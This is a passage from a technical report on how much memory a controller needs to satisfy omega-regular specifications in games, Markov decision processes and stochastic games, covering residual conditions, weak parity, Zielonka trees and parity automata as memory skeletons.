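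Casares and Ohlmann proved that if an omega-regular specification needs no memory in finite graphs where the agent makes all the choices, it needs none in any game, finite or infinite, even with an opponent. Both later characterisations rely on this theorem. It is stronger than the corollary of Gimbert and Zielonka's result because it places no condition on the opponent.

The theorem depends on asking for one policy that wins from all starting states. For an agent that starts in one fixed state and makes every choice itself, Newman and Plummer show that the detour and inner-loop conditions alone are exact. The consent rule satisfies both, since repeating a loop never takes consent away. Such an agent could follow the rule without memory, because it chooses its own route to the desk and can fix in advance which record to open. An agent needs memory to follow the rule only when something outside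 its control decides which consent comes first.

### The tests applied

The table gives the results for five specifications, with labels on transitions.

| Specification | Ordering | Detour | Inner loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release before a check, and eventually a release | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Never open a record without consent (two records) | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Eventually p, and eventually q | Fails | Fails | Fails |
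| Infinitely often p, and infinitely often q | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Never crash, and eventually deliver | Holds | Holds | Holds |

"Eventually p and eventually q" fails every test. Suppose an inspector has to visit two rooms, each of which leads back to the same corridor. After visiting either room, the inspector still has to visit the other, so neither residual includes the other. The detour condition fails because repeating the first visit forever misses the second room, and skipping that visit misses the first.

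The courier's specification passes because its two parts never conflict when outcomes are certain. An acceptable run contains no crash, so cutting or repeating one of its loops cannot introduce a crash. Repeating the loop preserves a delivery made inside it, and at least one of the two changes preserves a delivery made elsewhere on the run.

For prefix-independent specifications, all histories have the same residual, and the detour condition holds automatically because only the repeated part of a run matters. Newman and Plummer show that the only remaining test is whether u^ω or v^ω is acceptable whenever (uv)^ω is.

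This condition resembles Gimbert's submixing condition, but it applies only to loops that repeat exactly, so more specifications satisfy it. Newman and Plummer's example is "two b's in a row occur only finitely often", over the letters a and b. The sequence (ab)^ω is acceptable, but it is a shuffle of two unacceptable sequences, (aabb)^ω and (bbaa)^ω, so the specification is not submixing. It still passes the test for loops that repeat exactly. If u^ω and v^ω both contain bb infinitely often but neither u nor v contains it, then u and v both begin and end with b, so uv contains bb where they meet.

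### Deciding the question by computer

In the 2024 conference version of their paper, Casares and Ohlmann gave the first characterisation of memoryless specifications that covers all omega-regular specifications. They describe the automata that recognise memoryless specifications and derive an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether the specification given by a deterministic parity automaton needs memory. Eryk Kopczyński had earlier found a method for prefix-independent specifications, but it searches through all games up to a certain size, which takes n^O(n²) time for an automaton with n states. When memory is unnecessary, his method does not show why.

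The states of the automata in Casares and Ohlmann's theorem can be ranked from better to worse, with finer rankings for the later numbers in the acceptance condition. The rankings reflect how favourable the history has been so far. One can add silent transitions, which move the automaton between states according to these rankings without reading a label, without making the automaton accept any new sequences.

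Idir gives a simpler characterisation that uses a single ranking, the order on the states of an ordered Büchi automaton. This is a nondeterministic automaton whose states are totally ordered and which can always move to a lower state by an accepting transition. It accepts a sequence if some run on it uses accepting transitions infinitely often. Idir proved that these automata recognise exactly the memoryless omega-regular specifications. For example, a Rabin condition with n pairs needs n + 1 states, one for each pair and one in which the automaton waits before committing to a pair.

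### Labels on states and on transitions

So far in this section the labels have been on transitions, but the MDPs in this report have them on states. More specifications are memoryless when the labels are on states. One example, from *Positional Determinacy with Colored Vertices* (Berthon and Le Roux, 2026), is "from some point on, a and b alternate forever", which requires memory when the labels are on transitions.

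Suppose labels are on transitions, and a single state has two transitions back to itself, one labelled a and the other b. A memoryless agent always takes the same transition, so it never alternates between a and b. If labels are on states instead, the agent has to move between an a-state and a b-state to alternate. The policy "from a go to b, and from b go to a" does this without memory, because the current state shows which label came last.

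Casares, Ohlmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Infinite Lexicographic Products of Positional Objectives* that any specification that is memoryless with labels on transitions is also memoryless with labels on states, because one can move each state's label onto its outgoing transitions. The converse is false, as the alternation example shows. Newman and Plummer show that an omega-regular specification is memoryless with labels on states if and only if remembering the previous label is enough with labels on transitions.

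Histories that end in different labels cannot lead to the same state, so they cannot create a conflict there. The ordering condition therefore has to hold only between histories that end in the same label. The two loop conditions have to hold only if the agent sees the same label each time it reaches the state where it makes a different choice.

This weaker version changes nothing in the table. The hub, the desk and the junction each show the same label on every visit, and that label does not reveal what happened before. The extra information helps only when the last label is the fact that the agent has to remember.

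Berthon and Le Roux also show that when states carry labels from a finite set, the prefix-independent specifications that are memoryless for both players are exactly the parity conditions on ordered pairs of consecutive labels. In the alternation example, the pairs ab and ba get the number 0, while aa and bb get 1, so the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even exactly when repetitions eventually stop.

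### Why temporal logic can express them all

Some omega-regular specifications cannot be expressed in LTL, such as the rule that a check takes place at every even-numbered step. Newman and Plummer proved that all such specifications need memory. Every memoryless omega-regular specification can therefore be expressed in LTL, whether the labels are on states or on transitions.

LTL cannot count in cycles, for example by distinguishing odd from even numbers of steps, and neither can a memoryless agent. Suppose we extend a history u by v repeatedly. If the residual of u is included in that of uv, then the residual of uv is included in that of uvv, because adding the same extension to both histories preserves the inclusion. So when any two residuals are comparable by inclusion, the sequence of residuals only grows or only shrinks. An omega-regular specification has finitely many residuals, so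 the sequence eventually stops changing and cannot keep alternating between odd and even repetitions.

This argument covers counting in the finite beginning of a run. Newman and Plummer rule out counting in the repeated part with a game in which the opponent chooses how many copies of a segment come first, and the agent must add the right number to reach an acceptable total. A memoryless agent cannot determine how many to add.

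The theorem means that someone who wants memoryless rules does not have to look beyond LTL to find them. But a rule written in LTL is not guaranteed to be memoryless, since LTL also expresses every specification in the table above.

### Combining rules

A notation in which every specification is memoryless would be valuable because it would make controllers easier to find. Finding a controller for an arbitrary LTL formula in a game takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Newman and Plummer point out that if the specification is known to be memoryless, an algorithm can check the memoryless policies one by one, which takes only polynomial space.

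Such a notation cannot allow the free use of "and", "or" and "not". Each of the three can turn memoryless rules into one that needs memory:

- "Eventually p" and "eventually q" need no memory, but their conjunction does.
- "Never p" and "never q" need no memory, but "never p, or never q" does. An adviser who may see the files of either of two competitors, but not both, has to remember whose files they have seen.
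- "From some point on no p, or from some point on no q" needs no memory, but its negation, GF p ∧ GF q, does.

Newman and Plummer generalised this observation in a theorem about classes of specifications that are closed under "and", "or" and "not", under taking residuals, and under replacing each label by a fixed finite sequence of labels. If every member of such a class is memoryless, the class contains no prefix-independent specification except the two trivial ones, which accept everything or nothing. For example, if the class contains GF p, then swapping the labels p and q gives GF q, and closure under "and" gives GF p ∧ GF q, which is not memoryless. The theorem leaves open whether there is an interesting class without nontrivial prefix-independent members, but a notation that cannot express "infinitely often" or "from some point on" would be of limited use.

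Joining rules with "or" is the easiest of the three to control. Casares and Ohlmann proved that if two omega-regular specifications are memoryless and at least one of them is prefix-independent, their disjunction is memoryless. The theorem does not apply to the adviser's rule because neither of the rule's parts is prefix-independent.

"And" is harder to control, even when it joins only safety rules. The consent rule combines two rules, one for each record, and neither needs memory on its own. Two teams could each write one of these rules and test it successfully on a memoryless agent, even though no memoryless agent can follow both rules at the desk. The tests therefore have to cover the whole list of rules together.

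The ordering condition helps to predict which lists make memory necessary. Separate consents do, because each history permits something that the other forbids. In a game without chance, an agent needs no memory for graded clearances, because the histories form a ranking. For example, if the agent may open confidential files after either of two clearances, but secret files only after the higher one, the ranking runs from no clearance through the lower to the higher.

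Some kinds of rule can also be combined without requiring memory. Several rules of the form "never p" are equivalent to one rule that forbids all the listed events, and several rules of the form "from some point on always c" merge in the same way. Newman and Plummer show that one rule of each of these two forms can be combined with one rule of the form "infinitely often q" without creating a need for memory. The same holds in MDPs, because the combination becomes a Rabin condition once the modeller replaces the forbidden states with final states without q. A robot without memory can therefore stay out of every forbidden area, eventually remain in its own building and keep returning to its charging station. If it also has to keep returning to a second place, it may need to remember which of the two it visited last.

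## Does chance in the environment raise the memory needed?

Chance in the environment can raise the memory needed. The courier's specification needs no memory in games without chance, but the robot needs memory at its junction. The specification is a small case of a simple parity game, where the largest number that ever occurs must be even, a condition Bouyer and colleagues call weak parity. A single occurrence of a number can decide whether a run satisfies this condition, whereas an ordinary parity condition ignores numbers that occur only finitely often.

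### The largest number ever seen

Without chance, the same choice at a state is right after every history. Suppose the agent has two options there. For each option, let e be the largest even number that can be the maximum of what follows. The agent takes the option with the larger e. Let n be the largest number in its history. If n is even or smaller than e, the agent can succeed with this option. If n is odd and larger than e, it cannot succeed with either option, because no continuation has an even maximum above n. If neither option allows an even maximum, the agent takes the one that allows the smaller odd maximum, since it can then succeed only if n is even and nothing later exceeds n.

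Repeated visits to the state do not change this. If the largest number of a successful run lies on a loop through the state, the agent can repeat that loop forever. If the number comes after the last visit, the agent can leave on its first visit, the way the run finally left. If the number came before the first visit, the agent can repeat any loop the run took, or leave as the run did if it took none. Bouyer and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that neither the agent nor an opponent needs memory for weak parity in games without chance.

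They also give a small MDP in which the agent does need memory. On the way to a decision state, the run shows a 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise only 0s. The agent then chooses between a safe action and a risky one. After the safe action, only 0s follow. The risky action shows a 1, followed by either a 2 or only 0s, with equal probability.

| Largest number so far | Safe action succeeds with probability | Risky action succeeds with probability |
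|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | ½ |

The courier faces the same probabilities at its junction, where parking is the safe action and taking the corridor is the risky one. An agent that remembers whether it has seen a 1 therefore succeeds with probability 3/4, while every memoryless policy, pure or randomised, succeeds with probability 1/2.

Without chance, a continuation either works after a given history or fails, and the agent can prefer the one that works after more histories. With chance, as here, it has to compare probabilities. The risky action works half the time after either history, while the safe action always works after one and never after the other. The agent therefore has to know which history occurred to choose the better action.

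### Two histories, one junction

The same construction works for many other specifications. A history is undecided if some of its continuations are acceptable and others are not, so that its residual is neither empty nor the set of all sequences. If an omega-regular specification has two undecided histories u and v with different residuals, and the labels are on transitions, we can build a finite MDP in which no memoryless policy is optimal.

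Chance picks one of two starting states, with probability 1/2 each. A path labelled u leads from one of them to a junction, and a path labelled v leads from the other to the same junction. (With a single starting state, the first labels of u and v go on the two chance transitions, which requires both histories to be non-empty.)

Assume first that one residual contains the other, say that every continuation acceptable after u is also acceptable after v. Choose three continuations:

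- w is acceptable after v but not after u. It exists because the residuals differ.
- x is acceptable after both. It exists because u is undecided, so something is acceptable after u.
- y is acceptable after neither. It exists because v is undecided, so something is unacceptable after v.

Since the specification is omega-regular, we can choose all three so that they eventually repeat, which a finite MDP can produce. At the junction, the agent has a sure action that leads to w and a gamble that leads to x or y with probability 1/2 each. The sure action always succeeds after v and always fails after u, while the gamble succeeds with probability 1/2 after either. These probabilities match the weak parity example, so an agent with memory succeeds with probability 3/4 and one without memory with probability 1/2.

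If neither residual contains the other, each history permits a continuation that the other forbids. At the junction, the agent chooses between these two continuations through actions with certain outcomes, as in the example of the desk with the two records. An agent with memory then succeeds with probability 1, while an agent without memory succeeds with probability 1/2.

So if an omega-regular specification needs no memory in MDPs, all its undecided histories have the same residual. In games without chance, it was enough for the residuals to form a ranking. Under the rule about graded clearances, where secret files require the higher of two clearances, the residuals form a ranking but are not all the same. Suppose the agent arrives at a terminal with the lower clearance or with none, and must either open a confidential file or run a script that opens a secret file with probability 1/2 and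 otherwise opens nothing. It should open the confidential file if it has the lower clearance, but run the script if it has none, because opening the confidential file would then certainly break the rule. An agent that has forgotten whether it has a clearance cannot make both choices correctly.

The condition also restricts the form of memoryless specifications. While a run is undecided, the effect of the next label cannot depend on the labels before it. Each label therefore settles the run as a success, settles it as a failure, or leaves the agent's obligations unchanged. If all the labels in a run are of the last kind, a prefix-independent rule decides the run. For "reach q, with no p before it", q makes the run a success, p makes it a failure, and a run with neither is unacceptable. For "infinitely often q, and never p", p makes the run a failure, and the prefix-independent rule is GF q.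 Every pattern shown earlier to be memoryless in MDPs has this form.

This condition is not sufficient. "Infinitely often p, and infinitely often q" is prefix-independent, so all its histories have the same residual, yet the agent needs memory at Randour's junction. But the condition does make a sufficient test easier to apply. The modeller can make every settled outcome final, which leaves only the prefix-independent rule. If that rule is submixing, Gimbert's theorem guarantees a pure memoryless optimal policy.

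When the labels are on states, this condition, like the ordering condition, only has to hold between histories with the same last label. For example, suppose the specification is "never two alarms in a row". If the labels are on transitions, an agent at a junction may not know whether the last step raised an alarm, and it might need to know this to choose between an action that is certain to raise one alarm and a gamble. The agent needs no memory if the labels are on states, because the current state shows whether there is an alarm.

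### An exact condition for MDPs

Bouyer and colleagues proved a characterisation that also covers the prefix-independent part. It generalises monotony and selectivity, Gimbert and Zielonka's conditions for games without chance, and applies to any given memory skeleton, not only to memoryless policies.

Monotony concerns a choice that the agent makes once. For any two MDPs that could follow a junction and any state m of the skeleton, one of the MDPs must be at least as good as the other after every history that takes the skeleton to m. If the better MDP depended on the history, a policy based on this skeleton could not always choose correctly, since it would treat all these histories alike. Bouyer and colleagues prove that monotony is necessary by using a junction with two paths leading to it, like the one above.

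For omega-regular specifications with labels on transitions, monotony comes down to the residual condition, applied to each memory state separately: undecided histories that lead to the same memory state must have the same residual. This is enough for monotony because histories with the same residual give the same probabilities of success, and after a decided history the choice makes no difference. (The equivalence assumes that different outcomes of one action can have different labels. Bouyer and colleagues attach the label to the action, which excludes some gambles.)

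Selectivity concerns a choice that an agent faces repeatedly. Suppose that two MDPs share a state, and that every path from this state back to itself returns the skeleton to the same memory state. Selectivity then requires that an agent that can use both MDPs does no better than an agent restricted to one of them.

Weak parity fails selectivity if the skeleton stores nothing. Suppose that an agent has two actions at a state. The first leads with probability 1/2 to a final state that shows only 0s, and otherwise shows a 1 and returns. The second is the risky action from before. An agent that can only use the first action succeeds with probability 1/2, because once a 1 has occurred it never sees a 2. With only the second action, the probability is also 1/2. With both available, an agent with memory tries the first action, and if a 1 appears it switches to the second, which gives a probability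 of 3/4. Randomising recovers part of this advantage. If a memoryless agent takes the first action with probability p, it succeeds with probability

½ + p(1 − p) / (2(2 − p)),

which is at most 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

According to the theorem, pure policies based on a skeleton are optimal in every MDP if and only if the specification is monotone and selective with respect to that skeleton. The theorem also covers expected payoffs and more general preferences, provided that improving one part of a lottery never makes the whole lottery worse. Preferences that rank lotteries by a probability or an expected value always meet this condition. A preference for seeing some label with probability exactly 1/2 does not, because improving one branch can move the overall probability away from 1/2.

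For weak parity, the agent only needs to store the largest number seen so far. Histories with the same largest number have the same acceptable continuations, so monotony holds. For selectivity, suppose a run returns to a state infinitely often, always with the same stored number m. The stored number never falls, so m is the largest number in the whole run. If m is even, returning forever is a success, and if the agent can guarantee this, it can do so with a single action. If m is odd, or if every policy risks not returning, a successful run eventually leaves the state for good and stays in one of the two MDPs. The agent can then choose the better MDP from the beginning. The memory needed grows with how many different numbers can occur, but not with the number of states in the environment.

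The proof that the two conditions are sufficient uses induction on the number of choices, as Gimbert's does. At a state with several actions, monotony implies that one action is at least as good as the others whatever the history, and selectivity implies that the agent gains nothing by switching to another action on a later visit. The proof then replaces everything an arbitrary policy does after reaching this state with a policy that always takes the chosen action there. This works only if the replacement policy is optimal after every history, including those it would not itself produce.

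Bouyer and colleagues show that this stronger requirement, called subgame perfection, requires no extra memory if one skeleton is enough in all environments. If a policy acts badly after some history, they add a new starting state and a path with the same labels as that history, then look for a policy that is optimal from the new start as well. There are only finitely many pure policies based on the skeleton, and each extension rules out at least one, so the process ends. An agent therefore does not need a larger skeleton to recover as well as possible from a situation its own policy would have avoided. The result fails when the required memory depends on the environment. In a class of games about average energy levels, finite memory is always enough to play optimally from the start, but acting optimally after every history can require infinite memory.

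### A budget with discounting

For weak parity, chance increases the memory needed by a fixed amount. It can also make every fixed skeleton inadequate. Suppose each step has a reward, which may be negative, and choose a discount factor λ between 0 and 1. The specification is that the discounted sum

r₁ + λr₂ + λ²r₃ + …

is at least 0. Without chance and without an opponent, the agent can simply maximise the sum. If the maximum is at least 0, it succeeds, and otherwise success is impossible. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that a memoryless policy can maximise a discounted sum, so the agent needs no memory.

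In an MDP, a memoryless policy still maximises the expected discounted sum, but it may not maximise the probability that the sum is at least 0. Bouyer and colleagues prove that no skeleton is enough in every MDP. Take any skeleton and let it read a sequence of 1s. It has only finitely many memory states available for these labels, so there are two numbers n < m such that it is in the same memory state after n ones as after m ones. Now build an MDP in which chance decides, with probability 1/2 each, whether the agent has received n or m rewards of 1 when it reaches a junction. It has two actions there:

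- The sure action costs exactly enough to bring the sum to 0 after m ones. After n ones, the earlier gains are smaller and the cost is discounted less, so the sum becomes negative.
- The gamble leads with probability 1/2 to a cost so large that the sum is negative in either case, and otherwise to no further costs.

An agent that can tell the two histories apart succeeds with probability 3/4 by taking the sure action after m ones and the gamble after n ones. Any policy based on the given skeleton treats both histories alike and succeeds with probability 1/2.

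In this MDP, a larger skeleton that counts up to m would be enough, but it would fail in another MDP with larger numbers. The agent has to keep track of how much it has gained so far, and the number of possible amounts is unlimited. An omega-regular specification does not have this problem, because its parity automaton provides a skeleton that is enough in every MDP.

Chance has an even larger effect when the agent must satisfy a parity condition without exhausting an energy budget. Bouyer and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem, called energy parity. Without chance, finite memory is always enough, though the amount depends on the number of states in the environment. With chance, an agent may need infinite memory even when it has no opponent.

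### How much the case without chance reveals

Bouyer and colleagues characterise the memory needed with and without chance separately, and in 2023 they listed the connection between the two as an open question. The residual argument partly answers it for omega-regular specifications with labels on transitions. If a specification needs no memory without chance but has two undecided histories with different residuals, adding chance makes memory necessary.

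The argument does not settle the question for prefix-independent specifications. For these, the answer depends on whether random outcomes can make it worthwhile to alternate between actions when it would not be without chance. Gimbert's theorem rules this out for many of these specifications, including every Rabin condition. The theorem does not apply to "two b's in a row occur only finitely often", which needs no memory without chance but is not submixing.

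Without chance, Casares and Ohlmann's algorithm decides in polynomial time whether a specification requires memory. For MDPs, Bouyer and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can check monotony and selectivity for reasonable classes of specifications. The difficulty lies in selectivity, since checking monotony for omega-regular specifications only requires comparing the states of a deterministic automaton.

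### Adding an opponent to chance

Probabilities are a poor model of some parts of an environment, such as a person who may be trying to make the agent fail. A stochastic game models these parts as an opponent who chooses the actions in some states, while chance still determines the outcomes. Studying memory directly in such games is difficult, but results about MDPs often carry over.

Suppose that the agent has an optimal pure memoryless policy in every MDP where it makes all the choices, and that the opponent, who wants the opposite, has one in every MDP where the opponent makes all the choices. Gimbert and Zielonka proved that both then have optimal pure memoryless policies in every stochastic game. Bouyer and colleagues extended the theorem to finite memory. If one skeleton is enough for the agent in its MDPs and another is enough for the opponent in theirs, both can play optimally in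 every stochastic game with the product of the two skeletons, which runs them side by side. For weak parity, both sides need to remember only the largest number so far, so the product adds nothing and the same skeleton is enough in every stochastic game.

The result depends on policies being pure. Bouyer and colleagues show this with a specification in which every step is labelled +1 or −1 and the long-run average must be exactly 0. If the agent makes all the choices in a graph, a randomised memoryless policy is enough, because it can mix loops with positive and negative averages in the right proportion. An opponent who makes all the choices needs no memory either, because it can violate the specification by repeating one loop with a non-zero average. When the two take turns choosing +1 or −1, an agent with one bit of memory can answer each choice with its opposite and keep the average at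 0. Without memory, the agent chooses +1 with some fixed probability. If this probability is at least 1/2, the opponent always chooses +1, and otherwise always −1, so the average differs from 0 with probability 1.

Dantam and Mayr (2026) give a more extreme example in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*. They construct a prefix-independent objective for which both sides have optimal randomised memoryless policies in all MDPs, yet the agent needs infinite memory in games, even those without chance.

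A different theorem, by Gimbert and Kelmendi, does extend randomised policies to stochastic games. It requires the objective to be prefix-independent and to satisfy the mirror image of the submixing condition, which means that interleaving two acceptable sequences must give an acceptable one. The resulting policy stores the opponent's most recent choice in each of the opponent's states, so the number of memory states can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Dantam and Mayr proved that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. In their example, the opponent makes k two-way choices in each round, and then the agent makes k of its own. Each pair of choices affects two accounts, and the average of every account must be positive. The agent can succeed by matching all k choices, but any policy with fewer than 2ᵏ memory states has a positive probability of failure against some opponent, even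 if it randomises. In MDPs, randomised memoryless policies are enough for the same objective.

Less memory is needed for mean-payoff parity, which requires a positive average reward and a parity condition. This objective could describe a machine that must earn more than it costs and satisfy a temporal specification. In MDPs, a randomised memoryless policy is enough, whereas a pure policy may need exponentially many memory states. In stochastic games, Dantam and Mayr show that a randomised policy needs at most as many memory states as the parity condition has even numbers.

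They also show that the agent cannot always succeed with fewer memory states. In their example, the opponent picks an even number x, and the agent loses x − 1. The agent then picks an odd number y and earns y + 1. If it picks y = x − 1, it gains 1 in each round, and the larger of the two numbers is even. A larger y would violate the parity condition if the agent kept choosing it against the same x, and a smaller y would give a net loss. The agent therefore has to remember x. With n possible values of x and fewer than n memory states, it cannot guarantee any positive probability of success.

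### Uncertain probabilities

So far the transition probabilities have been known, but engineers often estimate them from data. A robust MDP allows for errors in these estimates by giving each state-action pair a set of possible probability distributions. Once the agent has chosen an action, the environment picks the distribution from this set that is worst for the agent. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, study this model for parity conditions. They assume that linear inequalities define each set, for example by keeping every probability within a fixed distance of its estimate.

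Asadi and colleagues treat the environment as the agent's opponent in a stochastic game and prove that both have optimal policies that are pure and memoryless. This kind of uncertainty therefore does not increase the memory that an omega-regular specification requires. The states of a parity automaton are enough, as in an ordinary MDP. The environment may have exponentially many relevant choices, but the algorithm avoids constructing the game explicitly. It improves the agent's policy step by step and computes the worst case for each policy in polynomial time. In experiments, it scales much better than solving the explicit game on problems where actions have many possible outcomes, but it is slower on a problem with few.

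The result assumes that the environment chooses separately for each state and action, and can choose differently on each visit. The agent therefore can't learn anything about future outcomes from past ones. But engineers are often uncertain about a single fixed fact that affects several states. Suppose a control panel has two switches, one of which releases gas, and the agent doesn't know which. Earlier in the run, a harmless test shows a light that identifies the dangerous switch. At the panel, the agent must press one of the two, and the specification is "never release gas". An agent that remembers the light succeeds with certainty. A memoryless agent presses the left switch with the same probability whichever switch is dangerous, so in the worse case it succeeds with probability at most 1/2. The agent needs memory here to learn which environment it is in, whereas no agent needs memory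 to avoid a set of states in an MDP with known probabilities.

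## How much memory is enough, and can random choice replace it?

For every omega-regular specification, an agent in a finite MDP needs no more memory than it takes to track the state of a deterministic parity automaton that recognises the specification. This follows from the theorem that parity conditions need no memory, because an agent that tracks the automaton's state only has a parity condition left to satisfy. The automaton often has more states than the agent needs, and sometimes the agent can choose actions at random instead of using memory.

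### The automaton as memory

The product MDP combines a finite MDP with state set S and a deterministic parity automaton with state set Q for an omega-regular specification φ. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is the environment's current state and q is the automaton's state just before it reads the label L(s). This label takes the automaton from q to a state q′, and we assign that transition's number to (s, q). If the agent takes action a, the product moves to (s′, q′) with probability T(s, a)(s′).

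The automaton is deterministic, so each history of the original MDP determines the automaton's state and corresponds to exactly one history of the product. Policies for the two MDPs therefore correspond too, and corresponding policies give matching runs the same probability. A run satisfies φ exactly when the matching run of the product satisfies the parity condition. Because the product is a finite MDP, it has an optimal policy that is pure and memoryless, which is a table with one action for each pair (s, q). The agent can use this table in the original MDP by running the automaton alongside the environment. This gives a pure finite-memory policy that has the automaton as its skeleton and is optimal for φ.

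The skeleton depends only on the specification. A new building requires a new table with |S| · |Q| entries, but the same |Q| memory states are enough whether the building has ten rooms or ten million. They are also enough against an opponent, because both sides have optimal pure memoryless policies for parity conditions in stochastic games. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) builds on this theorem.

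A converse holds for games without chance. Bouyer, Randour and Vandenhove (2023), in *Characterizing Omega-Regularity through Finite-Memory Determinacy of Games on Infinite Graphs*, proved that if one finite memory skeleton is enough for both sides in all such games, on finite and infinite graphs, the specification must be omega-regular. Their proof builds a parity automaton by combining the skeleton with a second automaton that tracks the residual. The theorem would be false for finite graphs alone, because neither side needs memory on them when the specification is that the long-run average reward is at least 0, which is not omega-regular. Randour notes that such a specification can require infinite memory on infinite graphs.

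The automaton can be much larger than necessary. Suppose a run must satisfy at least one of two parity conditions, each with the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5. Casares and Ohlmann (2025), in *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ_2^0) objectives*, construct a parity automaton for this kind of specification. It has 20 states, one for each way to merge the two lists of odd numbers without changing the order within either. Yet the specification needs no memory in MDPs, since parity conditions are prefix-independent and submixing, and joining such conditions with "or" preserves both properties.

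### The cost of translating LTL

An engineer who writes a rule in LTL has to translate it into a deterministic automaton. The usual method constructs a nondeterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula, and then makes it deterministic, which can increase its size exponentially again. For some formulas, no method avoids this growth.

Suppose that a front desk registers any number of n-bit codes and that a visitor must later quote one of them. An LTL formula can express this by requiring a registration before the quote such that, for every i from 1 to n, the i-th bits of the registered and quoted codes match. The formula uses the LTL operator X ("at the next step") to refer to later bits, and its length grows roughly with n². A deterministic automaton, however, has to track which codes the desk has registered. There are 2ⁿ codes and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) sets of codes.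 No two sets can share an automaton state, because the visitor may quote a code that belongs to only one of them. For n = 5, the automaton needs more than four billion states.

An agent in a particular environment may need far fewer memory states. If the agent is the visitor and can quote any code, it only has to remember one registered code, which takes 2ⁿ states, or 32 for n = 5.

### A lower bound from residuals

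A skeleton that has to work in every MDP cannot save memory in this way, because undecided histories that lead to the same memory state must have the same residual. It therefore needs at least one memory state for each residual of an undecided history, which means more than four billion for the five-bit codes. (As before, this assumes labels on transitions.)

For regular safety properties, this lower bound is exact. An automaton with one state per residual recognises such a property, because a run violates the property exactly when it reaches a point with no acceptable continuation. Once a history is decided, the agent's choices can't change whether the property holds, so decided histories need no separate memory states.

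The bound is also exact for the specification "visit each of k target sets at least once". The agent has to remember which of the 2ᵏ possible combinations of sets it has visited. Once it has visited all k, it no longer needs to remember anything, which leaves 2ᵏ − 1 memory states.

*Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) proves that 2ᵏ − 1 is also the exact number of memory states needed in games without chance. In its example, the opponent names a target i each round, and the agent either visits i and goes on to the next round or visits every other target and ends the game. The agent wins if it visits each target the first time the opponent names it and ends the game as soon as the opponent repeats one.

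An agent with fewer than 2ᵏ − 1 memory states loses this game. For each memory state m, let Sₘ be the set of targets that make the agent end the game when the opponent names them. The k targets have 2ᵏ − 1 proper subsets, so at least one, X, differs from every Sₘ. The opponent always names a target that belongs to exactly one of X and Sₘ, where m is the agent's current memory state. If the target is in X, the agent visits it and the game continues. If the target is in Sₘ, the agent ends the game without having visited it, because all its earlier visits were to targets in X. If the game never ends, the agent visits only targets in X and so misses at least one target.

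This example depends on an opponent naming the targets. If the targets are named at random, an agent without memory can visit each one as it comes up, and with probability 1 they all come up. The example also depends on the agent being able to visit a target in more than one place. Bose and colleagues show that k memory states are enough for k targets if every target is a single place. In that case, an agent that can win can force its way from at least one of any two targets to the other, so it can fix an order in advance and remember only which target comes next. For ten targets, that is 10 memory states instead of 1023.

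### Incomparable residuals

The opponent in these games has to keep the run from visiting all k target sets, which is a safety property. For k = 2, this is the rule for the adviser who may see the files of either of two competitors but not both. In a game without chance, an agent following such a rule can save memory by assuming that it has visited more targets than it really has. If a plan leaves some target unvisited under this assumption, it also does so in reality. In each position, the agent only has to distinguish the largest sets of visited targets from which it can still succeed, and none of these sets contains another.

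Among the subsets of k targets, the largest collection in which no set contains another consists of all subsets of size ⌊k/2⌋. The agent needs as many memory states as there are sets in this collection, which is the binomial coefficient C(k, ⌊k/2⌋). For k = 5, it needs 10 states instead of 31.

Bose and colleagues show with a three-stage game that the agent cannot manage with fewer. Let k = 2p + 1. The opponent first visits p targets of its choice, then the agent has to visit p, and finally the opponent visits p more. If the agent repeats exactly the opponent's first p targets, the run visits at most 2p targets, and at least one remains unvisited. If the agent visits even one other target, the opponent can visit all the remaining ones. The agent therefore has to remember which p targets the opponent chose.

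Thomas Colcombet, Nathanaël Fijalkow and Florian Horn proved in 2014 that this method works for every safety property in games without chance. The number of memory states needed is the size of the largest collection of residuals in which none includes another. The consent rule for two records has two such residuals, one after consent for A alone and one after consent for B alone, so one bit is enough.

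An agent in an MDP cannot save memory by assuming the strictest case, for the same reason the courier could not. A skeleton that works for all MDPs therefore needs 2ᵏ − 1 memory states for the rule "never visit all k target sets".

### Labels that must recur

A Muller condition lists acceptable sets of labels, and a run satisfies it if the set of labels that occur infinitely often is on the list. Stefan Dziembowski, Marcin Jurdziński and Igor Walukiewicz determined in 1997 exactly how much memory each Muller condition needs in games without chance. Horn (2009), in *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree*, reviews their method, which uses a tree of sets named after Wiesław Zielonka.

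The root of the tree is the set of all labels. Below an acceptable set come its largest unacceptable subsets, and below an unacceptable set come its largest acceptable subsets. A branch ends when a set has no subsets of the opposite kind. To find the number of memory states, we work upwards from the leaves:

- A leaf counts as 1.
- An unacceptable set with children has the same count as its highest child.
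- An acceptable set with children has the sum of its children's counts.

The sum is necessary because an agent in an acceptable set must not let the run settle in any of the unacceptable subsets. It tries to leave each of these subsets in turn, and has to remember which one it is trying to leave. In an unacceptable set, the agent only has to settle in one acceptable subset, and it can use the same memory states whichever subset that is.

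For "each of k labels infinitely often", the root is acceptable and has k children, each a leaf with one label missing, so the agent needs k memory states. Visiting k target sets repeatedly can thus take much less memory than visiting each of them once. In the repeated task, an agent that can succeed can always force another visit to each set, so it can visit the sets in a fixed order. If every target is a single place, k memory states are enough for either task.

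| Specification | Games without chance | One skeleton for all MDPs |
|---|---|---|
| Visit each of k target sets | 2ᵏ − 1 | 2ᵏ − 1 |
| Never visit all k target sets | C(k, ⌊k/2⌋) | 2ᵏ − 1 |
| Visit each of k target sets infinitely often | k | k |

In 2007, Krishnendu Chatterjee extended the upper bound from the Zielonka tree to stochastic games that the agent can win with probability 1. In MDPs, the bound holds even when the agent cannot win with probability 1. The agent first maximises the probability of reaching a state from which it can win with probability 1, which requires no memory, then follows Chatterjee's policy. This is optimal because, with probability 1, every run that satisfies a Muller condition eventually reaches such a state.

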